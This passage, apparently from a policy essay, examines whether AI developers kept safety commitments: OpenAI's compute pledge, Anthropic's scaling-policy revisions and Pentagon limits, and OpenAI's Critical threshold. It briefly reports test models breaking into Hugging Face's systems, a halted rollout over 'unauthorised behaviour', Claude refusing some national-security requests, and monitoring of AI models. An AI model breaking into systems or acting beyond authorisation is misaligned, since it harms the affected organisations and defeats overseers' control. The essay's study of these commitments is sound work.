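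The outcome is therefore fairly classed as *revised*, and the new version requires less of OpenAI than the old one. This follows from OpenAI's own statements, whether or not Kahn's sources are right, although OpenAI would say that it only explained what it had always meant. Outsiders cannot verify whether the company has used the promised amount of computing power, and on the loosest reading it has until July 2027 to do so. If the sources are right, OpenAI quietly fell short and rewrote the promise once the shortfall was public, as the decision rule predicts.

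### Staff as witnesses

The public learned about the shortage of computing power because people left. Leike posted his complaint after resigning, and Kahn's article appeared four days later. OpenAI had already disbanded the team by then, so the disclosure could not get it more computing power.

According to Kahn, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back equity they had already earned if they criticised the company or even admitted that the clause existed. Those who refused to sign would lose the equity anyway. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. But such a clause can keep people quiet without being enforced, and Kahn's sources said they stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their equity or both.

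When OpenAI made the pledge, its staff were not free to report a breach, so compliance was hidden from outsiders. In its reply to the senators, OpenAI also said that it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. That moved promises of this kind towards the restricted step of the scale, but probably not all the way, because employees presumably still have to keep budgets confidential.

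Members of the Superalignment team knew what their own team received, but not necessarily what every other team spent on alignment. Their accounts are therefore strong evidence against the claim that the team got its 20%, but weak evidence against the company-wide version that OpenAI now defends. They may also be biased, since they had lost a fight over resources and few researchers think they have enough chips. And because all six sources worked on or near the same team, their accounts are not independent. The accounts are more credible because the sources took a risk by talking and differed on when the trouble began.

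Disbanding the team removed the people best placed to tell whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. Nobody's ordinary work now depended on receiving the 20%, so nobody would notice in the course of their job if it failed to arrive. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left OpenAI in the preceding months. Researchers who resign can still describe what happened while they were there, but they can't see how later budgets are allocated.

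David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left in 2026 after more than three years and wrote in The Atlantic, under his own name, that the company's safety culture was broken. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he complains that OpenAI fixes problems only after they emerge. This may be more important than the compute budget, but it is a judgement about the company's general approach and does not show whether OpenAI kept any particular promise.

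An inspector could check this promise better than a disgruntled employee could. Checking it needs no new science, unlike checking a promise about a model's hidden objectives. OpenAI sets compute budgets every quarter, and an inspector with permission to read them, perhaps one of the evaluators that companies have begun to let in, could add up the figures. The inspector and the company would first have to agree on what counts as alignment research, and that might take longer than the check itself.

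### Explanations other than cost

The shortfall has at least four possible explanations. The most obvious is expense, since any chip the team used was unavailable for OpenAI's products. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

One explanation is that the promise was vague. The pledge is a poor test of Chayes and Chayes's account of broken promises because the 20% had no agreed meaning. Vagueness explains the later argument well but not the refusals, because OpenAI wrote the pledge and could have told the team at any time how much computing power it was owed.

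Another explanation is that the team lost Sutskever, who had defended the promise. In November 2023 Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and five of them said the shortage got worse after he left. Theories of norms would predict this. However, one source said that the team had been short of compute from the start, in which case Sutskever's absence made the problem worse but did not cause it. Altman ran the company when it made the pledge and when it disbanded the team. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him as saying that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety.

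OpenAI may also have stopped believing in the research plan. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones. OpenAI said it had folded the team into its wider research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considers this defensible, though he thinks critics have good reason for scepticism. OpenAI had warned in its 2023 post that priorities would "evolve substantially", and a company shouldn't use chips on a plan it has given up. But the timing weakens this explanation, because by the sources' account managers refused the requests while the plan was still official. OpenAI had also promised the compute for alignment, and a new plan for solving that problem would need chips too.

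A single case isn't enough to separate these causes. The most likely explanation seems to be the cost combined with Sutskever's departure, since someone has to argue for an expensive promise every quarter if it is to be kept.

### Compute and engineers in 2026

OpenAI made new claims about its safety spending after July 2026, when models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that a new system for monitoring the company's models used "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", where inference compute is the computing used to run a model.

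The match with the 2023 figure is a coincidence, and the two figures are percentages of different totals. If OpenAI monitors a tenth of all its computing, the system uses computing equivalent to 2% of the total. If it monitors half, the figure is 10%. The company did not say how much it monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the monitoring covered frontier models in most internal and external settings, so the amount has probably grown. It cannot be inferred from prices either, because OpenAI has said that it will not bill customers for the monitoring (Constantin, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026).

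OpenAI could argue that this spending counts towards the old pledge. The Superalignment team had planned to use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and the 2023 post included scaling up such methods for deployment. In the made-up example, the narrowest reading requires only 20 of the 2,700 units in the fourth year, and a monitoring system alone could use that many. A break-in might therefore lead OpenAI to meet the literal terms of its promise, three years after it allegedly refused chips to the team it had set up to do the research.

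Other statements from the same period contain no figures. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was increasing the compute it devotes to understanding how its systems reason. Altman told TIME that the company had redirected a significant amount of compute and researchers to alignment and monitoring, according to The Deep View.

Brockman was more specific about staff, saying that OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August, as TheWrap reports. Outsiders do not know how many production engineers OpenAI has, whom it counts as one, or how long they stayed in security work. If there were 400, the company moved 100, which amounts to about eight person-years of work if they returned after a month and 100 if they stayed for a year. Security work also differs from alignment research because it limits what a model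 can reach and does not change how the model behaves. Around the same time, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and gave its duties to senior staff elsewhere, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, which cites the Financial Times. The 25% figure does not account for any resulting loss of safety work.

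These claims describe what OpenAI has already done, so it cannot break them, though they may be false. If they are true, they are evidence that expense alone does not stop OpenAI from spending on safety. It described "great cost and delays" to its research in 2026, even though no promise of a fixed share required it to accept them. But it needed the safeguards to resume training its own models, whereas the Superalignment team was working on a danger that the company thought was years away.

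A more useful claim would state the share of all chip-hours spent on alignment research in a particular quarter and list the projects included. Outsiders still could not check it directly, but they could compare one quarter with the next, and employees would have a definite number to contradict.

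## Promises to pause development at a danger threshold

A promise to stop building a model is potentially the most expensive safety commitment AI developers have made. It is also far more visible than OpenAI's pledge of computing power, since anyone can read the promise and see whether the company releases a model. But the company usually runs the tests that determine whether a model has reached the danger threshold, so it can avoid a pause by concluding that the model has not. The promise is therefore harder for outsiders to verify than it appears.

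### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards. ASL-3, for example, covered models that could help someone make a dangerous weapon, and required stronger protection against theft and misuse than ASL-2. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had deliberately left the levels from ASL-4 upwards largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would need.

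Under this structure, Anthropic would have to pause if it became able to build a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards before it had those safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. People later argued about how firm an implicit requirement could be.

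The policy had an exception from the start, and Anthropic later widened it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the change. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From October 2024 it could also do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. The change turned an exception that would almost never have applied into one that ordinary competition could trigger in any year.

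The October 2024 version also softened what Anthropic would do if safeguards were late. The company had originally committed to pause or delay. Under the new version, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and two senior executives could approve simpler measures if these gave the same assurance. Zhu (2026), who compares successive safety frameworks in *Silent Revision*, found no mention of this change in the company's account of the revision.

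By 2025, Anthropic's commitment to pause was weaker than its reputation suggested, but the company had not abandoned it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, so anyone who read only the summary could have missed the weakness. The body of the policy also kept some drastic remedies, including a promise to delete a model's weights.

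### The security standard of May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, shortly before the company released Claude Opus 4. According to EgoistAI's blog post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, this version narrowed the ASL-3 security requirements. Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards that same month.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, describes the disagreement about those requirements in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Some people believed the standard was meant to stop even a technically sophisticated Anthropic employee with authorised access from stealing model weights, while others thought the company was aiming lower. Karnofsky considers the higher aim unrealistic in the time available and thinks Anthropic probably met the lower one.

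This may be the closest the promise came to delaying a product. If the standard covered sophisticated insiders, Anthropic was probably not ready for a model that needed ASL-3, and its policy would have required interim measures or a delay. Otherwise, the launch could go ahead. The timing is awkward for Anthropic, but it does not prove that the launch prompted the change, because a company might notice an ambiguity in a rule only when it first has to apply it. If the old text did cover those insiders, the change weakened the requirement, and the outcome is *revised*.

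Anthropic did keep a less costly part of the policy. When it could no longer make a good case that its models carried little risk of helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon, it added the ASL-3 protections, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. According to Karnofsky, this took a lot of work across the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the products and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners who sold access to the models had to run the same classifiers. He believes Anthropic would not have managed this without something like its policy. He has a stake in that conclusion, but his account is specific and provides some evidence that a moderately costly public promise can change what a company does.

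### What version 3 removed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer says or implies that the company will pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons. Earlier versions treated protecting the weights of more capable models against theft by governments as a duty, but this is now a recommendation to the industry.

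Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's default. The company used to commit to strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now commits to weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and that it promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards where the cost is comparable.

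Anthropic also removed a threshold that its models would have reached sooner. Under version 2.2, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in detail how it had made the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 keeps only the higher threshold for automated research, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. It recommends that developers make a strong safety argument at that point, but Anthropic does not commit to making one if other developers do not.

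The company replaced the pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which it will grade itself, and Risk Reports every three to six months. In each Risk Report, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains its decisions to go ahead. The Roadmap's goals are not binding. By 2 April 2026, Anthropic had reported achieving two of them: launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on its data retention policies.

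Anthropic replaced one very costly promise with several less costly ones that are mostly easy to verify. The two-factor hypothesis would predict that a company's promises shift in this direction. The two goals Anthropic met so quickly are weak evidence of anything beyond this shift, since launching a project is much easier than finishing one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still included the appendix on commitments related to competitors.

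### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

One of the three main reasons Anthropic gives in its announcement is that its tests were less decisive than it had hoped. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. The company also has more powerful models by the time such studies finish. It had expected that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, and an uncertain result is unlikely to do that.

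Anthropic had also hoped that governments would coordinate safeguards by the time its models became very dangerous, but governments moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness and growth.

The remaining reason is that the higher levels could require measures no company can take alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable cyber attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

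Competition is behind all three. In Williams and Freund's summary of the argument, the danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic stopped and the others did not, less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

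Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argues that the policy gave Anthropic a powerful incentive not to notice that a model had crossed a threshold. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect model weights from state-backed attackers in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be the same. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, he described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

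Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would work, because he expects outsiders would mostly see it as a false alarm as long as the evidence of danger is ambiguous. He helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and says that a voluntary pause was never one of their main aims. He wanted companies to work hard on safeguards because falling short of their own published standards would be embarrassing.

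Finally, he thinks that rigid promises can do harm when the people making them predict the future badly. Employees who find a required measure unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights may also have drawn attention from less interesting but useful security work. This resembles Holmström and Milgrom's point that rewarding one task can lead people to neglect another, though here the cause would be an internal priority rather than an outside ranking.

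### The critics' replies

Williams and Freund accept much of this reasoning but think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal and perhaps provoked regulators. They expect a much milder reaction to a Risk Report in which the company concludes that the danger is too high and then justifies releasing the model anyway. A pause would also have shown that the company took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it.

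Critics respond to the argument about competition that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it has. They also think the company could have kept more promises that do not depend on its rivals and would have been a relatively small burden, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many well-informed outsiders regard the change as a broken commitment, and some now consider all such commitments worthless. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that developers depend on investors who will not tolerate safety promises that reduce returns. Gallagher, who cites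 the prediction, argues that Anthropic's policy failed because its requirements applied only to Anthropic.

Anthropic's argument that tests are ambiguous is a poor reason to drop a promise to pause, because a cautious company could treat uncertainty as if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when safeguards were available at what it called "reasonable costs", but it was unwilling to promise the same where that might mean years of delay. Its argument about incentives is stronger, because a company that will lose a lot of money by reporting a danger is badly placed to judge it, but that is also a reason to let someone else judge.

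Karnofsky says that the poor prospects for regulation were already known, and that the rewrite was mainly meant to correct flaws in the policy's design. That may well be how he saw it, but the flaw he describes in most detail is that the policy would soon have required something extremely expensive.

Williams and Freund see three options for a company that could not meet its own standard: pause, leave the promise in place and use its exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They cautiously prefer the last, because a company that relied on the exception would be tempted to understate the danger. Their list leaves out intermediate promises, such as a delay of a few months while outsiders examine the model, which would still set Anthropic back but would not require it to stop competing.

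### Clauses about competitors

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework and listed a new exception among the changes. It reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities (OpenAI's two danger levels) without comparable protection. This exception depends on a public event, another company's release, whereas Anthropic's 2024 exception could depend on a guess about how soon a rival would reach a threshold.

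Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company consider marginal risk when it decides whether to deploy a model. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what rival models have already made possible. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack was 1% before AI, that a competitor's model has raised it to 5%, and that a new model would raise it to 5.5%. That is 4.5 percentage points above the level before AI, but the new model's marginal risk is only half a point. If five companies in turn each add half a point, the chance rises from 5% to 7.5%, though each can describe its contribution as small.

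Google also made its threshold for AI research vaguer in the same revision. The old threshold referred to a substantial acceleration compared with 2020–2024, such as a doubling. The new one refers only to "historical rates". According to Zhu, Google said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Meta changed its framework without changing the version number. Zhu found that by 28 March 2025 Meta had replaced the file it published that February. The new file covered only models that would exceed the capabilities of the best available, whereas the original also covered models that would match them. Meta also reworded its condition for withholding a model. In April 2026 it issued a longer framework under a new name, and Zhu lists the old instruction "Do not release" among the passages that changed.

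| Change to a promise | When | Did the company's own account identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic replaces a pause with interim measures | October 2024 | No |
| Meta stops covering models that only match the best available | By March 2025 | No, and the version number stayed the same |
| OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a rival releases without them | April 2025 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind may weigh marginal risk against competitors | September 2025 | Not fully |
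| Anthropic drops the implied unilateral pause | February 2026 | Yes, at length |

Under these clauses, one careless company can loosen the promises of all the others. If a developer with no safeguards releases a dangerous model, OpenAI may relax its protections, and Google may decide that its own model adds little to the danger. Each relaxation then gives another company a reason to relax further. AI Lab Watch's proposal for conditional commitments also made each company's promise depend on the rest, but meeting its condition triggered more caution rather than less. Still, a company could reasonably argue that its restraint achieves little when the same capability is already on sale elsewhere.

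### What changed across twelve revisions

Zhu's study goes beyond the famous examples, covering every public version of twelve developers' frameworks except three that Zhu could not retrieve. Seven of the developers had issued at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, recording whether each stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or was new.

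Companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75%) of the 306 existing commitments they changed in substance. The proportion stays between 67% and 78% if any one company is left out, so the result does not depend on a single company. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy alone, Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments and strengthened four.

The 75% figure leaves out commitments that stayed the same and 173 that were new. Excluding the new ones from the total leaves 537 commitments, of which companies weakened, removed or relocated 43%, strengthened 14% and left 43% unchanged. If every new commitment counts as an improvement, then weakenings, removals and relocations make up slightly less than half of all changes. Meta's 2026 revision, for instance, weakened 11 commitments, strengthened 13 and added 57. But Zhu weights every commitment equally and counts a statement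 that a company "may" do something as a commitment. Several additions of that kind would not make up for the loss of a promise to pause.

Zhu also checked whether readers could learn about each change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Eight of the twelve revisions had such an account. The other four were all by xAI. On a strict measure, the accounts failed to identify 64% of 392 changes. This includes cases where a company named the commitment or its general subject but did not explain what had changed or in which direction. A lenient measure, which counts only changes that the account did not point to at all, gives 30%.

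On the strict measure, companies failed to identify 70% of the commitments they had weakened, removed or relocated, compared with 52% of those they had strengthened. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mentioned the subject of a change about as often in both groups, but were less likely to say clearly what had changed in the first. Zhu does not claim this was deliberate, since the people who write such accounts may simply be proudest of the new parts.

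Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long, but it did not fully identify 58 of the 86 changes. For example, it never mentioned that the company had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. For most of its smaller revisions, Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every edit, but it did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

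The study's only author held the hypothesis, wrote the coding rules and settled the disagreements. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did the repeat checks, and no other person coded the texts independently. The models' codes closely matched the final codes on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but matched much less closely on whether the company had announced the change. In a sample of fifty commitments, agreement on announcements fell below the level that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. The 75% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure or the gap between 70% and 52%.

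The gap is also uncertain because only 54 of the changes in the revisions with an account strengthened the policy, and changes within one revision are not independent. The statistical test therefore overstates the strength of the result. Still, the gap ran in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. Another reasonable concern is that Claude models judged their own maker's policy, although the results were not flattering to Anthropic.

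Counting how often companies weakened each type of commitment would come close to directly testing whether cost predicts which ones are kept. Promises about what must happen after a bad test result can stop a product, and strict security is expensive, while disclosure usually costs less. Instead of that count, Zhu's appendices give the share of changes that companies failed to identify: 53% for promises about consequences, 55% for security and 69% for disclosure. Companies were apparently more open about changes to the costlier types, perhaps because outsiders would have asked about those anyway. But Zhu draws no conclusions from these differences, and they do not show whether costlier promises were weakened more often. Other researchers could do the count from Zhu's published coding sheet, preferably after grading each promise's cost without looking at whether it was weakened.

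Zhu also compared revisions made before and after 1 January 2026, when a California law began to require large developers to justify material changes. Companies failed to identify 60% of changes before that date and 67% after it. The increase may be chance, since there were only three revisions before the date and five after, but there is no sign that the requirement made companies more forthcoming.

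### The Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The reviewers described this as moving the goalposts and said it had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

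Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They relied on public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026, and on a survey that five companies completed. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

The institute is not a neutral observer. It says it publishes the index partly to put reputational pressure on companies, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI. Several reviewers share its concerns. One, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said that companies were now planning to release new systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. His claim goes further than the clauses, which permit weaker safeguards under certain conditions. The finding that the companies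 loosened their pledges is less open to bias, because readers can check it against the documents. However, it is not fully independent of Zhu's evidence, because both draw on the same frameworks.

The grades are also a rough measure of how much the rewrite hurt Anthropic's reputation. The company received a C+ overall in the winter 2025 edition, when it still had its pause commitment, and another C+ after dropping it. It remained first of the nine companies and received a B- for its safety framework. The reviewers urged it to restore the commitment, and other parts of its work may have raised its grade. But if even a hostile panel ranked it above its rivals, the rewrite probably hurt the company much less than a long pause would have.

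### Rewriting a promise and breaking it

Anthropic can argue that it broke no promise, because it always reserved the right to revise its policy, as the Seoul commitments also allowed, and did so before its models reached the higher levels. Karnofsky objects to the assumption that any loosening is dishonourable, and would rather people judged each change on its merits. If a company could never correct a mistaken promise, it would have good reason to promise very little.

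But a pause commitment is meant to restrain a company when stopping has become expensive. If the company can drop the commitment as that moment approaches, the commitment offers little protection in the cases it was written for. People may also have relied on Anthropic's commitment when they took jobs there or argued that governments could leave safety to the developers. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

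The pause promise should therefore be classified as *revised*, and the revision counts as erosion because the new text demands less. The promise was clearly not kept, but calling it a breach would obscure the difference between Anthropic, which changed its rules, and a company that releases a model in violation of its current rules, as xAI did with its coding model. A developer could make revision less convenient by committing to a notice period, so that any weaker rule would apply only to models it starts training a year or more later. It could still weaken its rules, but doing so would not help it release its next model.

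All four developers loosened these promises even though the texts were public and campaigners were watching, as the decision rule predicts when a pause costs far more than rewriting the promise. Cost is a plausible cause, since Anthropic largely cited expense and competition to explain its change. But nobody can compare these cases with pause commitments that companies made in secret, so publicity may have delayed or limited the changes. Developers have also delayed or paused some work in 2026, so they may still pause without a fixed promise.

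There is better evidence that visibility affects how companies retreat from their commitments. OpenAI apparently fell short on a promise of computing power that outsiders could not check, and did not say so. Anthropic could hardly have ignored its well-known promise to pause, so it rewrote the policy first and defended the decision publicly. Companies gave less explanation when they changed less famous wording, as when Anthropic softened the pause in 2024 or Meta replaced its policy file. Those texts were public, but few readers compare two versions of a policy line by line.

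## Costly limits put to the test in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each gave up money or time for the sake of safety. Such a sacrifice is evidence against the hypothesis that companies abandon expensive promises, but only if the company had promised beforehand to make it. If a company delays a model for its own reasons, it has been cautious but has not kept a promise.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

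According to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company would not let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. It argued that current models were too unreliable to select targets alone and that mass AI surveillance threatened Americans' privacy. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted contractors to accept "all lawful uses".

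The Pentagon objected partly for practical reasons. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports, citing the court record, that Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Officials worried that it might also fail them during an operation. Anthropic developed a version called Claude Gov to handle more national security work but kept both restrictions.

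The dispute became public in February 2026. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026) reports. Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon formally designated it one in early March. Defence contractors must now certify that they do not use Claude in military work. Thubron writes that Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive this label.

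The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One law defines a supply chain risk as an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system, and in August a federal judge in California ruled the designation under it unlawful. The other covers "any person" able to deny or disrupt a system. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. The majority said the matter depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in her dissent that the law does not treat honest and open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk. The ruling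 lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work but does not bar other agencies from using Claude. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

Anthropic kept this promise even after the government began to punish the company. The limits were already in its terms when Hegseth demanded their removal.

Outsiders would have had trouble detecting a breach before the dispute became public. If Anthropic had quietly agreed to new terms in 2025, the Pentagon would have known, but it wanted the limits gone and had no reason to complain. The public cannot see how the military uses a model on classified systems. The promise therefore belongs at the restricted step of the verifiability scale. Once both sides were arguing in public, however, outsiders would have noticed a retreat.

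### What the refusal cost

Anthropic reported $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and the Pentagon contract was worth about 1.2% of that. This share understates the cost, because Anthropic also lost the revenue its models would have earned from defence contractors and later military contracts. The appeals court declined in the spring to suspend the designation, but it accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, most of it financial.

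Anthropic nevertheless grew very quickly. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that the company's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by early April and $47 billion in May. The dispute did not stop this growth, but nobody knows how fast the company would have grown otherwise, or whether the refusal won it any customers.

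The cost looked much larger in February, before any court had limited the ban. The refusal should be judged by the cost Anthropic could have expected then, which was high because the government was threatening to cut off Anthropic and everyone who does defence business with it. The refusal is therefore a counterexample to the hypothesis, because Anthropic kept a promise that was expensive and only partly checkable.

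In the same month, Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic made both decisions within weeks, so its general character cannot explain the difference between them. Both promises count as high-cost on a three-step scale, but a long pause could have made Anthropic lose its place among the leading developers, while the Pentagon was one large customer among many. Cost might still work as a predictor on a finer scale, but only if someone had drawn up that scale before knowing what Anthropic did.

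The two promises were also worded differently. Anthropic had stated two short prohibitions to the Pentagon, whereas its scaling policy only implied a pause and had exceptions. Chayes and Chayes would expect a company to keep a precise promise that is within its means. The decision rule suggests that Anthropic also kept the limits because rewriting them had become very damaging. A company can present a revised policy as the result of careful thought, but if it drops a limit days after a cabinet secretary demands it, everyone will see that it gave in.

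### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

Critical is the higher of the two danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For hacking, a Critical model is roughly one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The April 2025 version requires adequate safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release, and requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

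This requirement became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

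On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. It began releasing the model two days later, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities.

OpenAI kept its promise on a loose reading. Read strictly, the rule required OpenAI to halt all development of Astra until it had settled on adequate safeguards, but the company stopped only some of the work. OpenAI could reply that the work it continued was already under suitable controls, so there was no reason to stop it. Outsiders cannot easily resolve this, because OpenAI ran the tests, decided when the model counted as Critical and judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

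This discretion matters because a company that confirms a dangerous rating only once its safeguards are ready will rarely have to stop for long. OpenAI took 25 days to go from a possible Critical rating to a definite one, and then released the model within two days. The timing may have an innocent explanation, since careful testing takes weeks and OpenAI had paused some work in the meantime, but it would also suit a company that wanted to avoid a full halt.

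The threshold may not have caused the pauses. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* links OpenAI's training pause to that incident. The break-in gave OpenAI a strong reason to tighten its controls with or without the framework, so the case is weak evidence that the promise changed its behavior.

Keeping the promise also cost OpenAI less than a pause at a danger threshold might have. The company lost some weeks of training and some sales to customers who wanted the full hacking abilities, but it kept a year's flagship product because it could block the dangerous requests and sell everything else. A company can block requests for help with hacking, but it could not fix a model with hidden objectives that way. The cost of a pause commitment therefore depends partly on whether the company can separate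 the dangerous ability from the useful ones.

A later decision may have cost OpenAI more. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Their concerns were about unauthorised behaviour rather than hacking skill, so the Critical rule for hacking did not obviously require the halt.

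### Anthropic's delayed training run

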